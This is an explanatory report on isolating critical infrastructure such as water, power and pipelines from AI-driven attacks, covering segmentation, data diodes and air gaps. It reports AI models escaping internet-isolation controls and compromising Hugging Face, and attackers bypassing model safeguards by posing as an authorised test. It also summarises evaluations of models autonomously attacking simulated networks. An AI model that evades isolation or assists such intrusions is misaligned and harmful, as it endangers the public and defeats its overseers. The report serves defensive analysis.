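# Protecting critical infrastructure from AI by isolating systems and limiting connectivity: the proposals and their feasibility

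## Critical infrastructure, its control networks and the proposals to isolate them

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would quickly harm a whole society, such as electricity, water, transport, communications and hospitals. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US federal agency that helps operators defend these services, divides them into 16 sectors. CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, estimates that private owners hold roughly 50 to 85 percent of the assets, depending on the sector. Most decisions about what to connect or disconnect therefore fall to companies and local utilities. According to ARI, a US policy group, CISA's proposed tests for what counts as a sector consider more than its importance, including whether existing rules already manage its risks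 well enough.

### From a sensor to the internet

Most of these services run on similar control equipment, and a water utility is a good example. The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, according to American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable*. Pumps move water from a lake or well to a treatment plant, which filters and disinfects it. More pumps push it into storage tanks, and it then flows through pipes to homes, sometimes across many square miles.

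A sensor measures the water level in one of those tanks and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly operates equipment. If the water has dropped below a level set by an engineer, the PLC starts a pump. Other PLCs open valves, sound alarms or match the dose of treatment chemicals to the flow of water, a task mentioned in CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023). When the sensor, PLC and pump are on the same site, they can work together without an outside network.

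The PLC also sends the reading to the utility's SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which operators use to monitor and control equipment remotely. The signal may travel by wire, radio, mobile network or the internet. An operator who sees the tank draining faster than usual can send a command back along the same path, perhaps to start a second pump. Anyone else who gains control of that path or of the operator's workstation can also send commands.

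Engineers call all this operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Information technology (IT) covers the organisation's email, billing and document storage. The two are nominally separate, but many links join them in practice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), a guide written with CISA and British and Canadian partners, asks operators to map all of OT's connections, including those to corporate systems, vendors with remote access, the internet, cloud services and other critical networks such as neighbouring utilities. For example, an office report might include the tank's level, and a vendor might log in from another city to find out why the pump keeps tripping.

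Some controllers are connected directly to the internet, where a scan can find them. In July 2026, attackers used this route against more than 30 community water utilities in Minnesota (Help Net Security, *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities*, 2026). If a firewall or secure gateway protects the controller, an intruder must first steal remote-access credentials, break into the gateway or take over a workstation.

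### Why operators connected their plants

Many older control systems had no outside connection, and their owners relied on that isolation as their main protection. According to CSIS, the systems became less isolated when operators adopted the internet for efficiency and remote management. At a small utility, for example, one employee can check a distant tank without driving to it and receive an alarm at home after hours. An expert quoted in WaterWorld's *What recent cyberattacks reveal about securing water utility OT* also says the exposed PLCs are online because operators and the contractors who integrate their systems need remote access. Some use consumer tools such as TeamViewer and AnyDesk, according to researchers at the security firm Tenable cited by Help Net Security.

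Power companies have a further reason to keep outside connections. A transmission company exchanges data with neighbouring grids and with the independent system operator, which balances supply and demand across a region and, in much of the United States, runs the wholesale market. Without that link, the company's control room would lose the schedules and dispatch orders it works from.

In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson, who manages research on sabotage at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, argues that industry connected its most critical functions because connecting them was cheap and put off the security costs, and that no one weighed the full trade-off at the start. The savings appear every month, but the value of resilience is almost impossible to measure until an operator needs it.

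As control networks were linked to office networks, they often came to depend on them for login directories, storage, backups and even the correct time. An operator who disconnects the two without replacing those services may bring down the process that the disconnection should protect. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore distinguishes physical separation from isolation, which writers tend to confuse. Physical separation means that networks share no active equipment such as switches, routers or servers. Isolation means disconnecting a system from all other networks while it keeps working. Separation has to come first, because an operator cannot cleanly cut off a control network that runs through the same switch as the billing department. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. A firewall that blocks all traffic is not an air gap, because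 the wire is still there and a changed setting or an overlooked service can reopen the connection.

### Four threats that the proposals tend to mix

People who call for disconnecting infrastructure "because of AI" may be worried about different dangers, and a measure that works well against one may do nothing against another.

The most familiar danger is people who attack with AI tools. Steffenson points to Anthropic's statement that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. Work that once took a state's resources and months of reconnaissance is now quicker, and more people can do it. The executive Erik Vaughan made a related argument in a conference keynote, which Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty* reports in Czech. He said firewalls and divided networks had always relied on the unspoken assumption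 that a skilled person would need weeks to find the one badly configured machine, and that AI undoes this assumption. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* also lists advanced AI among the reasons for its guidance. Attackers don't always need AI, though. Vaughan says those in Minnesota didn't, because the controllers were connected through mobile modems with default passwords.

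AI agents that act beyond what their operators permitted are a separate problem. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet" (quoted in IT Brew) and compromised systems at the developer platform Hugging Face. According to Vaughan, the barrier was a software setting on a shared cloud machine, and the models got round it through a single overlooked service. Nobody had picked Hugging Face as a target. CSIS recommends public attribution, indictments and sanctions against hostile states, but none of these can deter an agent that exceeds its permissions. Disconnection still works here because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Vaughan claims that it makes an attack that a machine could have stumbled into require a human being, a plan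 and physical presence.

An air gap does not protect against AI that the operator has installed inside the plant. The US government is encouraging such installations. Starks (2026), in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wants AI built into critical infrastructure to protect it and has also urged chief executives to monitor how their companies use it. Vaughan would forbid AI from controlling anything inside an isolated network.

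The last kind of attacker is a hypothetical superintelligence, a system that surpasses people in nearly every field and works against them. There is no case to examine, so the argument rests on reasoning alone. Vaughan concedes that air gaps have failed against capable human opponents, as when the Stuxnet malware got into Iran's disconnected enrichment plant at Natanz, and that isolation will not stop an intelligence service with someone on the inside. A superintelligence could presumably recruit or deceive an insider too, so it is fair to doubt that an air gap would stop one. That doubt has little bearing on whether a town should take its pump controllers off the internet, because the likely intruder there is a person with a list of default passwords.

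### The proposals, from one plant to the whole world

The measures under discussion range from changes in one equipment room to decisions that would affect every internet user. In rough order of reach:

- Segmentation divides a network into zones with controlled traffic between them. CISA recommends it to water utilities, beginning with a barrier between the control network and office systems such as email.
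- One-way links rely on a data diode, hardware that lets data pass in one direction only, so that readings can leave a plant and commands cannot enter. Vaughan wants one wherever data has to leave a critical system.
- Air gaps are the answer of the writer Robin Sloan. Sloan (2026), in *The Galactica option*, suggests simply disconnecting things, electricity substations included. He puts the improvement in baseline security at about a thousandfold, which is a guess and not a measurement.
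- Removable media (USB drives, discs and other storage carried by hand between systems) replace the missing cable once an air gap is in place. Sloan accepts them as the price, and recalls that a USB stick brought an attack to isolated Iranian centrifuges.
- Rate limits cap how much data, or how many new connections, a system may send or accept in a given time. They would suit Steffenson's aim of limiting what attackers can reach without wholesale disconnection, although he does not mention them.
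- Emergency disconnection keeps the links in ordinary times and prepares staff to cut them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New guidance to help fortify Australia's critical infrastructure* sets the target at three months of isolation with the critical service still running.
- Manual operation means running equipment by people on site, without remote or automatic control. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, suggests that small operators rehearse it in a "Day Without Internet" drill.
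- Shutting down the internet would be a response to an AI that had escaped human control. Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, studied the option without endorsing it. He looked at manipulating the routing system, disrupting the domain name system and physically disconnecting key equipment, and found formidable technical and logistical barriers.
- Slowing AI means delaying frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, so that defenders can prepare. Anthropic tried a limited form of this when it organised Project Glasswing, a coalition of technology and security firms, before releasing Mythos Preview. Steffenson thinks that the project may buy time but will not change the underlying contest.

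A plant's owner can adopt most of the measures near the top of this list without anyone else's permission, which Vaughan considers their main advantage. He expects regulation to come too late and sees no reason for AI laboratories to slow down, whereas an operator can decide alone to pull a cable. This freedom is less useful to a utility with no security staff and no spare money, and Tenable's researchers say many small water systems are in that position.

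The proposers also disagree about when to disconnect. Vaughan and Sloan want control networks disconnected permanently, while CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate mostly ask operators to be able to disconnect and then keep working for weeks or months. Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the security company Xage, sees a weakness in waiting. He notes in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* that attackers often get in through trusted connections or stolen credentials well before any crisis response begins. CISA's planning scenario also assumes that intruders already have a foothold in the control network. But the Australian Signals Directorate accepts that complete physical isolation may be unworkable for organisations with widely scattered sites or with core operations that depend on internet-facing services.

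There is much less dispute about isolating controllers that are openly exposed to the internet. After the Minnesota attacks, CISA urged water utilities to take exposed systems down (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*).

### Which systems to take off the public internet

Vaughan would draw the line at systems whose takeover by an outsider could endanger many lives at once. His list has six entries:

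- control of the power grid
- water supply and wastewater treatment
- settlement of national payments
- air traffic control
- emergency dispatch centres
- command and control of weapons

The machines on the list would keep running, and those that need to exchange data would do so over private lines. Everything else would stay online, and he does not propose to slow innovation. He argues that making AI models trustworthy is a research problem with no deadline, whereas limiting what they can reach is an engineering problem with a known solution.

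The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a 100-day volunteer effort to help poorly resourced operators, also starts from human safety but arrives at a different list from Vaughan's. From the 55 functions that CISA regards as nationally critical, it selected nine groups as most immediate to life and safety. Electricity, water and emergency services appear on both lists. The institute adds medical care, food, rail and pipelines, and leaves out payments, air traffic and weapons. It also includes internet access and routing, which cannot be taken off the internet, and their inclusion counts against any plan to shut the network down. Payment settlement fits Vaughan's test loosely, since a failed transfer harms people only after some delay.

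The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, shows how hard it is to decide which of a company's systems to isolate. Fuel deliveries stopped although the attackers had hit the billing system and not the pipeline controls. Vaughan concludes that isolation should follow the risk of physical damage, so offices can stay connected. But if the company could not deliver without its billing system, isolating the controls would not have kept the fuel moving. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to begin with the smallest set of systems that the service needs to run, which may include some that look like ordinary office computers.

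## What AI changes about attacks on infrastructure

People who want to disconnect infrastructure because of AI argue that operators could accept the risk of connecting their systems when few people knew how to attack them, but that AI models now supply the missing expertise. Laboratory tests suggest that the models have much of it. But the people who have broken into American water systems in recent years needed very little expertise.

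### Simulated attacks on office and industrial networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and directs models to attack them. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's office network, with about 20 machines across four subnets (sections of a network). The attacker starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model gets up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) per attempt.

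In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, some of the improvement between April and May may be luck, since three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent.

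Results from July point the same way, though. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on a simulated network attack. The most capable US models reached 28.5 steps on average and Kimi K3 reached 17 (CAISI, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Kimi K3 finished it once in 10 attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model. AISI found that such models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability.

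AISI's only range that includes industrial equipment, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the IT part of the network, so AISI learned little from the failure about the model's ability to attack control equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. This is probably AISI's most relevant result for plant operators, though it rests on one model and one small network.

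AISI also estimates the longest hacking tasks each model can complete 80 percent of the time. It uses short, self-contained problems and measures their length by the recorded or estimated time an expert needs. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length models could handle was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview now solves all six of the longest problems, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the test can no longer measure the model's limit.

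AISI plants the weaknesses in its ranges, but Irregular, an evaluation firm working with OpenAI, tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, against 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 percent of the hard ones, against 17 percent. Neither model solved any in the top category.

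### How a test network differs from a defended plant

AISI cautions that its ranges differ from real networks. The model starts with access that a real intruder would first have to gain, no one is monitoring for attacks, there is no security software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but says it cannot tell how the model would perform against well-defended ones.

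A plant has other protections that an office network lacks. Many processes have safety functions that work independently of the control system, and an operator can walk to a pump and switch it off. To do lasting damage, an attacker has to understand the process well enough to get round both. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Dubber and Lazar of the Australian National University identified this stage as the weak point of AI attacks. They found AI tools that could carry out the first six of the seven stages in Lockheed Martin's model of a cyberattack more or less alone, but not the last, in which the intruder acts on the purpose of the attack. They found no public evidence at the time that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent, but they expect states to build such agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because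 threatening those services is a strong means of coercion.

Small utilities may closely resemble the test ranges. Hammer, who compiles official records on infrastructure attacks in a newsletter, cites a May 2024 finding by the US Environmental Protection Agency that over 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic federal cybersecurity requirements. Some had never changed default passwords, used one login for the whole staff, or left former employees' access switched on. Like the test ranges, a utility without security staff has no active defenders, and the foothold that AISI gives its models is often easy to get. The range results are therefore a better guide to the danger facing a small town than to the danger facing a large power company with a security team.

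The tests may also understate what a determined attacker could do. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more tokens.

### The argument that skilled attackers were scarce

Vaughan argues that defences relied on attackers needing weeks to find a mistake. That also made some targets unprofitable. Skilled attackers were few, and a small water utility could leave a security hole open for years because attacking it was not worth an expert's week. If a model can do the same work for a few dollars, the utility becomes worth attacking.

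*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) is a review of research on AI and infrastructure security from Australia's national science agency. Thapa and colleagues expect AI to cut the cost of an attack, increase the number of potential attackers and give defenders less time to respond. They add that operators designed their defences on the assumption that people would make the decisions on both sides, at human speed.

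AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These models tended to stall partway, so the figures are for an attempt and not a successful attack, but an attacker can afford many attempts at those prices.

The most obvious objection is that defenders can use the same AI tools. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest in which seven AI systems searched 54 million lines of code. According to Hammer, the systems found 54 planted flaws, patched 43 of them, and also found 18 real flaws, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Utilities are badly placed to benefit, because someone still has to install the patches on a running plant. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial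 cybersecurity at the equipment maker Siemens Energy, describes the problem in the trade magazine POWER as "minutes to exploit, months to recover". He has services to sell, but his account of the delay fits what others say about old control equipment. He also expects much more unsupported software this year, as suppliers concentrate on securing their current versions.

A second weakness of the scarcity argument is that states never lacked skilled people. US agencies reported in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had been inside American infrastructure networks, including water systems, for at least five years. If the group has not disrupted those services, the most likely explanation is that it is waiting for a crisis, which is how the agencies interpreted its presence.

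There is also limited evidence of attackers using AI to replace experts. Hammer notes that in early 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft described their models' help to state hackers as "limited, incremental". By November 2025 Anthropic had disclosed that spies had turned its AI on about 30 targets and left most of the work to it, by the company's estimate 80 to 90 percent. No outside party has confirmed that estimate, and Anthropic admits that the AI sometimes invented credentials.

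### How attackers got into water systems and controllers

The scarcity argument assumes that the holes take skill to find. In the intrusions below they did not.

In November 2023, the screen on a controller at a water booster station outside Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, displayed the message "You have been hacked". The station pumps water to two townships. The attackers did not need AI, because the controller was connected to the internet and still had its default password, widely reported to be 1111. The operators took the controller offline and ran the station by hand, and the water remained safe. US agencies later counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make across the country, including at least 34 in water and wastewater systems, and attributed the campaign to a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

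The January 2024 attack on Muleshoe, Texas, had a small physical effect. The attackers guessed passwords on a vendor-run control screen until one worked, and a storage tank then overflowed for about 30 to 45 minutes. Hammer takes this account from the US Treasury. The group called itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, and the security firm Mandiant has linked it to Sandworm, a Russian state hacking unit. Guessing passwords is tedious, but simple scripts could automate it long before language models existed.

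A further Iranian-linked campaign interfered more deeply with the equipment. In an advisory of April 2026, updated in July, US agencies reported that Iranian-affiliated hackers had been attacking internet-reachable PLCs in several sectors. According to Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion article that summarises the findings, the hackers tampered with project files, which hold the instructions a controller runs, and altered what operators saw on their screens. Some victims suffered disruption and financial losses, but the agencies did not document a catastrophic physical failure. Operators who can't trust their screens have to find out by other means what the machinery is doing, and may have to stop it in the meantime. In February 2020, a US gas company shut its pipeline for about two days after ransomware encrypted its operators' screens,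 although the attackers had never touched the controllers.

The hackers in the Iranian-linked campaign may have used AI, but they didn't need it to reach devices that anyone on the internet could reach. The same is true of the Minnesota attacks of July 2026, which hit the most utilities of these cases. Vaughan reports that default passwords were enough there. It is less clear how much those attacks disrupted water service.

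This weakens the claim that AI has made the connections too dangerous, since they were already dangerous without it. Hammer goes further and says that in all the confirmed incidents at American water, pipeline and power sites, the intruders used a simple opening, such as a password that staff shared, a factory default or a remote login that nobody had switched off. In his view, AI has made attackers faster but has not given them a new way in.

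He may be underrating what happens after attackers get in. The hackers at Aliquippa left a message, and those at Muleshoe made a tank overflow, but skilled attackers have done far more. In Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, Russian operators opened circuit breakers remotely, and about 230,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. With a model that could explain an unfamiliar controller or operate it directly, an amateur might cause a long outage instead of a nuisance. AISI's Cooling Tower result is the best reason to take this possibility seriously, but none of the water intrusions is an example of it.

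### The attack on Taiwan in July 2026

The closest thing to a real attack by AI agents on infrastructure took place in Taiwan, though some coverage overstates how close it came. Dream, an Israeli security company, found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files left by a system of AI agents. Over about four days, the system had mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records. ChinaTechNews' *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a repost of a CNN report, adds that the attack "extended to" the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* uses similar wording from the Financial Times.

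Dream's own description is narrower. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes the company as saying that the attackers expanded the operation to the energy companies by scanning them for misconfigurations, exposed administration pages and exploitable flaws. Dream confirmed break-ins at government bodies, but its description includes no break-in at an energy company and no interference with power. The published evidence shows at most that AI agents looked for weaknesses in Taiwan's energy sector.

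Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed AI-assisted attacks from overseas on government agencies and said the agencies had "handled" the incident (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). The ministry did not say who was responsible. Chinese involvement is suspected, partly because the attackers' documents contained simplified Chinese.

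The attack was partly autonomous. Up to eight agents divided the work, and when one approach failed they searched vulnerability databases and security research for another. The ministry, however, described a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source tool. People had chosen the targets, set the goals and assembled the system, as the security executive Kevin Surace points out in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*. They had also got past the model's safeguards by presenting the operation as an authorised security test. Dream says that building a system that works at this level takes careful tuning, which suggests that skilled labour has become more productive but is still necessary. Surace describes the weaknesses as familiar, including an interface that gave out employees' names and usernames without asking for a login.

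### Which of these attacks disconnection would have stopped

Taking the controllers off the public internet would have closed the route that the attackers used at Aliquippa, in Minnesota and in the Iranian-linked campaign of 2026. None of these cases required a full air gap, because a private line, or a gateway with its own credentials, would have kept out anyone who had only a default password to try. The Iranian-linked hackers might have looked for another route, such as an engineering workstation, which has to be able to reprogram controllers. A firewall will pass the workstation's commands whether the engineer or an intruder is using it.

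Muleshoe is a harder case because a vendor ran the control screen remotely. Disconnecting the screen would have kept out the people guessing passwords, but also the vendor, so the town would have had to wait for a visit or do the work itself. A login that locked after a few wrong guesses would have stopped this attack and kept the connection.

In Taiwan, disconnection would have done little to protect the agencies that lost data, since staff need to reach email accounts and personnel files over a network. It could have helped the energy companies, because a scan from the internet cannot find a control system with no path to the internet. In the 2026 cases in which AI agents under test reached real organisations, a software setting, not a physical gap, was supposed to isolate the agents.

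The simulated attacks begin inside the network, so they don't show that a model can enter one with no outside connection. People have done so, as with Stuxnet, but they needed a way to carry the malware in. Volt Typhoon's intruders, however, may already be inside. Cutting a plant's connections would end their remote control of anything they had installed there, but the operator would still have to find and remove it.

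## Separating control networks: segmentation, one-way links and air gaps

To cut off a control network, an operator has to know where it ends, which is often unclear after decades of added links. *CI Fortify*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in July 2026, gives a method for finding that boundary. Using the method is voluntary, since "must" in the guide marks best practice and has no legal force.

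### Finding the vital systems and their connections

The method's first five steps prepare the network so that the sixth, a plan for disconnecting in stages during an emergency, can work.

The operator first lists the few systems that the service needs. For a town's water supply, these might include the PLCs at the wells and tanks, the SCADA server and the radio links between them, but probably not the program that prints the bills.

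Next the operator identifies critical customers, such as military sites and other essential services, and sets a target for what it must keep delivering to them. A power company would set it in megawatts and a water company in millions of gallons a day. The target affects how many systems count as vital. A water utility may need one well and one pumping station to supply a hospital and the fire hydrants, while normal service for everyone could require nearly all its equipment.

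The third step is to group machines into zones according to how much depends on them and how exposed they are. A workstation that can reprogram every controller should not share a zone with a screen that only displays readings. Zones are useful even inside a network with no outside connection. *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a student paper (Vanlyssel, 2024), argues that Iran's engineers at Natanz trusted the air gap and put too few barriers behind it, so Stuxnet could spread from one infected machine to the rest. Internal barriers might only have slowed the malware, because staff who carried an infected drive to one computer could carry it to another. But the paper argues that a slower infection would have given the defenders more time to notice it.

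The fourth step is to map every connection between the vital systems and anything else. For each one, the operator records who owns the system at the far end, what information passes, how long the service can run without the connection and how much data loss it can tolerate. The operator also records how the signal travels, since a link that looks private on a diagram may run over a telephone company's equipment, a satellite or Wi-Fi. Staff add the firewall settings and the other organisation's emergency contacts, which they will need when they build the controls.

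### Why the number of connections matters

Suppose the map shows *n* connections, and an attacker has probability *p* of getting through any one of them. If the connections are independent, the attacker fails on all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of getting through at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 2 percent, an operator with 40 connections faces a chance of about 55 percent, because 0.98 to the 40th power is about 0.45. With four connections, the chance is about 8 percent. The 2 percent is illustrative, not measured. The table shows results for other values.

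| Chance of getting through each connection | 4 connections | 10 connections | 40 connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 10% | 33% |
| 2% | 8% | 18% | 55% |
| 5% | 19% | 40% | 87% |

To cut the chance of a break-in from 55 to 8 percent while keeping all 40 connections, the operator would have to make each one about ten times harder to break, lowering *p* to 0.2 percent. Removing 36 connections would have the same effect, and would still help if attackers improved. If AI tools raised *p* from 2 to 5 percent, the chance of a break-in would be 19 percent with four connections and 87 percent with 40.

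Real connections are rarely independent, though, and the formula can mislead in either direction. Suppose all 40 run through the same model of remote-access gateway, and the 2 percent is the chance that an attacker knows of a flaw in it. Then either every connection is open or none is, and the chance of a break-in stays at 2 percent even if the operator removes 36 of them. But when such a flaw exists, it opens every connection at once. Default passwords on mobile modems in Minnesota exposed more than 30 separate utilities in this way.

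Some connections are also weaker than others. If 39 of them each have a 2 percent chance of failing and the fortieth, which still has its default password, has a 90 percent chance, the chance that at least one fails is about 95 percent. Removing 36 of the sound connections lowers it only to about 91 percent, while removing the bad one lowers it to about 55 percent. An operator who counts connections without inspecting them could spend a year closing ones that add little risk.

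Independence fails again when one connection leads to another. An intruder who steals an administrator's password in the office may be able to use it on the gateway to the control network too, so the operator cannot treat the two barriers as separate chances of stopping him. The probability also depends on time. An attacker who can try often and with little effort will eventually get through a connection that would have held against a single attempt. The formula also covers only the connections on the map, so it leaves out an infected USB drive.

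### What defeats each grade of separation

The fifth step is to build separation into the remaining connections and create points where staff can cut them. The techniques differ in what an attacker has to overcome.

**Software rules** are the cheapest and weakest way to separate networks. A virtual local area network (VLAN) lets one switch carry both office and control traffic. The switch labels each message with a number and delivers it only to ports assigned that number. Because both networks share the switch, anyone who can change its settings can connect the two. The Australian Signals Directorate calls such controls "minimally effective" and accepts them only as a temporary step toward stronger ones.

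Mistakes can also break a VLAN's separation without any attack. Some switches copy their VLAN settings to one another automatically, and a link between two switches may carry networks nobody meant to put on it. The directorate wants staff to set up each switch by hand, list the networks allowed on each link, and manage the switches only from the most trusted zone. It also objects to Multiprotocol Label Switching (MPLS), in which a telephone company uses labels to keep its customers' traffic apart on shared equipment. It is wary of central programs that configure a whole network at once, because an intruder could exploit the layer between the policy an engineer writes and the settings the devices receive.

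**Firewalls and intermediate networks** offer more control but still depend on software. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* recommends placing a "demilitarized zone" between the control network and the office network. The control network copies its data to a server in this zone, where office staff can read it without connecting directly to a controller. The weak point is the firewall. Story and den Besten (2026) point out in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* that an attacker who finds a flaw in a firewall's software can change its rules. They expect such attacks to reach more organisations as AI speeds up the discovery of unknown flaws.

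Attackers with a valid login can also get past a working barrier. In Ukraine in 2015, the intruders sent infected documents to office employees, stole their credentials for the virtual private network (VPN, an encrypted connection for remote users) and used them to reach the SCADA systems without needing a second form of identification. Vanlyssel writes that nothing separated the office network from the control network, but if the attackers needed VPN credentials, there must have been some boundary, and a password was enough to cross it. He also cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which more than 60 percent of respondents said their industrial systems had outside connections and nearly half said their segmentation was inadequate.

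**Encryption** protects traffic that has to cross someone else's equipment. The directorate tells operators to treat every telephone company's service as "untrusted and potentially hostile". A dedicated device at each end encrypts traffic before it enters the company's network and discards any incoming message from outside the encrypted tunnel. An intruder inside the telephone company then cannot read the data or insert commands. The directorate advises against relying on the encryption built into control equipment, and staff should be able to manage the device only from the critical network.

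Even with encryption, an outage or an attack on the carrier still cuts the sites off from each other. Encryption also gives no protection if an intruder has taken over a computer at one end, because the tunnel will carry the intruder's commands too. Many controllers would obey those commands. Modbus TCP, a common industrial protocol, doesn't encrypt messages or check who sent them, according to *Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks* (2026).

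**Dedicated fibre or wavelengths** are an option for companies that own cable along their whole route. They can reserve a pair of glass fibres for the control network, or a single wavelength, since one fibre can carry several colours of light as separate channels. An intruder in the office network then has no shared switch to exploit. A digger can still cut both networks at once if they run in the same cable. A shared wavelength system may also fall short of full separation, because the directorate counts multiplexers, which combine signals onto one line, among the active equipment that separate networks must not share.

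**Full physical separation** extends to the supporting equipment, so nobody on the less critical networks should be able to control the backup generators and batteries. With the networks separated, an attacker needs someone to bring the attack in or create a new connection. A contractor could create one by accident, for instance by plugging a cable into the wrong socket. The directorate therefore tells operators to inspect their routing tables, which determine where a network sends traffic, and to test regularly from both sides whether a message can get across.

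### How a data diode works

A data diode suits a plant that has to send out readings and needs nothing back. Story and den Besten built one from about $70 of parts. They took two ordinary converters, which turn electrical network signals into light and back, and connected the transmitter of one to the receiver of the other with optical fibre. They ran no fibre in the opposite direction and taped over the transmitter on the receiving side. An attacker who controls every computer on that side still cannot send light back to the plant through the link.

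Which way an operator installs the diode depends on what it should protect. Armed forces and intelligence agencies let data flow only into a secret network, so that secrets cannot flow out. A plant lets data flow only out, because its owner worries more about someone changing the level of a tank than about someone learning it. An outward diode does not keep the readings confidential once they have left the plant.

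Most network equipment assumes that both sides can talk, and a diode breaks that assumption in several places:

- Two Ethernet devices normally exchange signals to agree on a speed before they open a link. With no light coming back, the sending converter never starts. Story and den Besten solved this with a splitter that feeds some of the sender's own light back into its receiver.
- A computer that knows another machine's network address has to ask for its hardware address and wait for an answer. They entered the address by hand.
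- The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries most internet traffic, begins with three messages. The sender asks to open a connection, the receiver agrees and the sender confirms. After that, the receiver acknowledges the data and the sender repeats anything that went missing. Across a diode the agreement never arrives, so the connection never opens.

Industrial protocols such as Modbus TCP and DNP3, which is common in electricity networks, run into the third problem. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes one solution, in which a program on each side of the diode imitates the missing partner. The program on the plant's side completes the three-message opening with the control device and acknowledges its data. It then passes the data to other software, which repackages it and may add error-correcting information before it crosses the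 one-way link. The control device gets its acknowledgement even if the data never reaches the far side, so operators need another way to detect missing data.

Some data sent through a diode is lost for good, because the receiver cannot ask for it again. Story and den Besten sent a billion bits through their diode 10,000 times with netcat, a common free program, and only 93.89 percent of the transfers succeeded. In tests with their own program on Linux, 99.99 percent of the losses occurred because the receiving computer read the incoming data too slowly and its memory buffer overflowed. Lost packets also tended to come in clusters, so a second copy sent immediately after each packet could be lost too. Their software, pydiode, instead sends a block of 100 packets and then repeats the whole block. At the end it sends a checksum, a short code calculated from the data, so the receiver can tell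 whether the transfer failed.

These tests took place between desktop computers, not in a working plant. But a tank reading is tiny compared with a billion bits, and a utility could resend it every few seconds, so the cheap diode is probably good enough for routine readings if someone at the utility can set up and maintain the software. Commercial versions can cost more than $100,000. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly installed diode can disrupt operations, for example by dropping the opening messages of a connection, and tells operators to get specialist advice.

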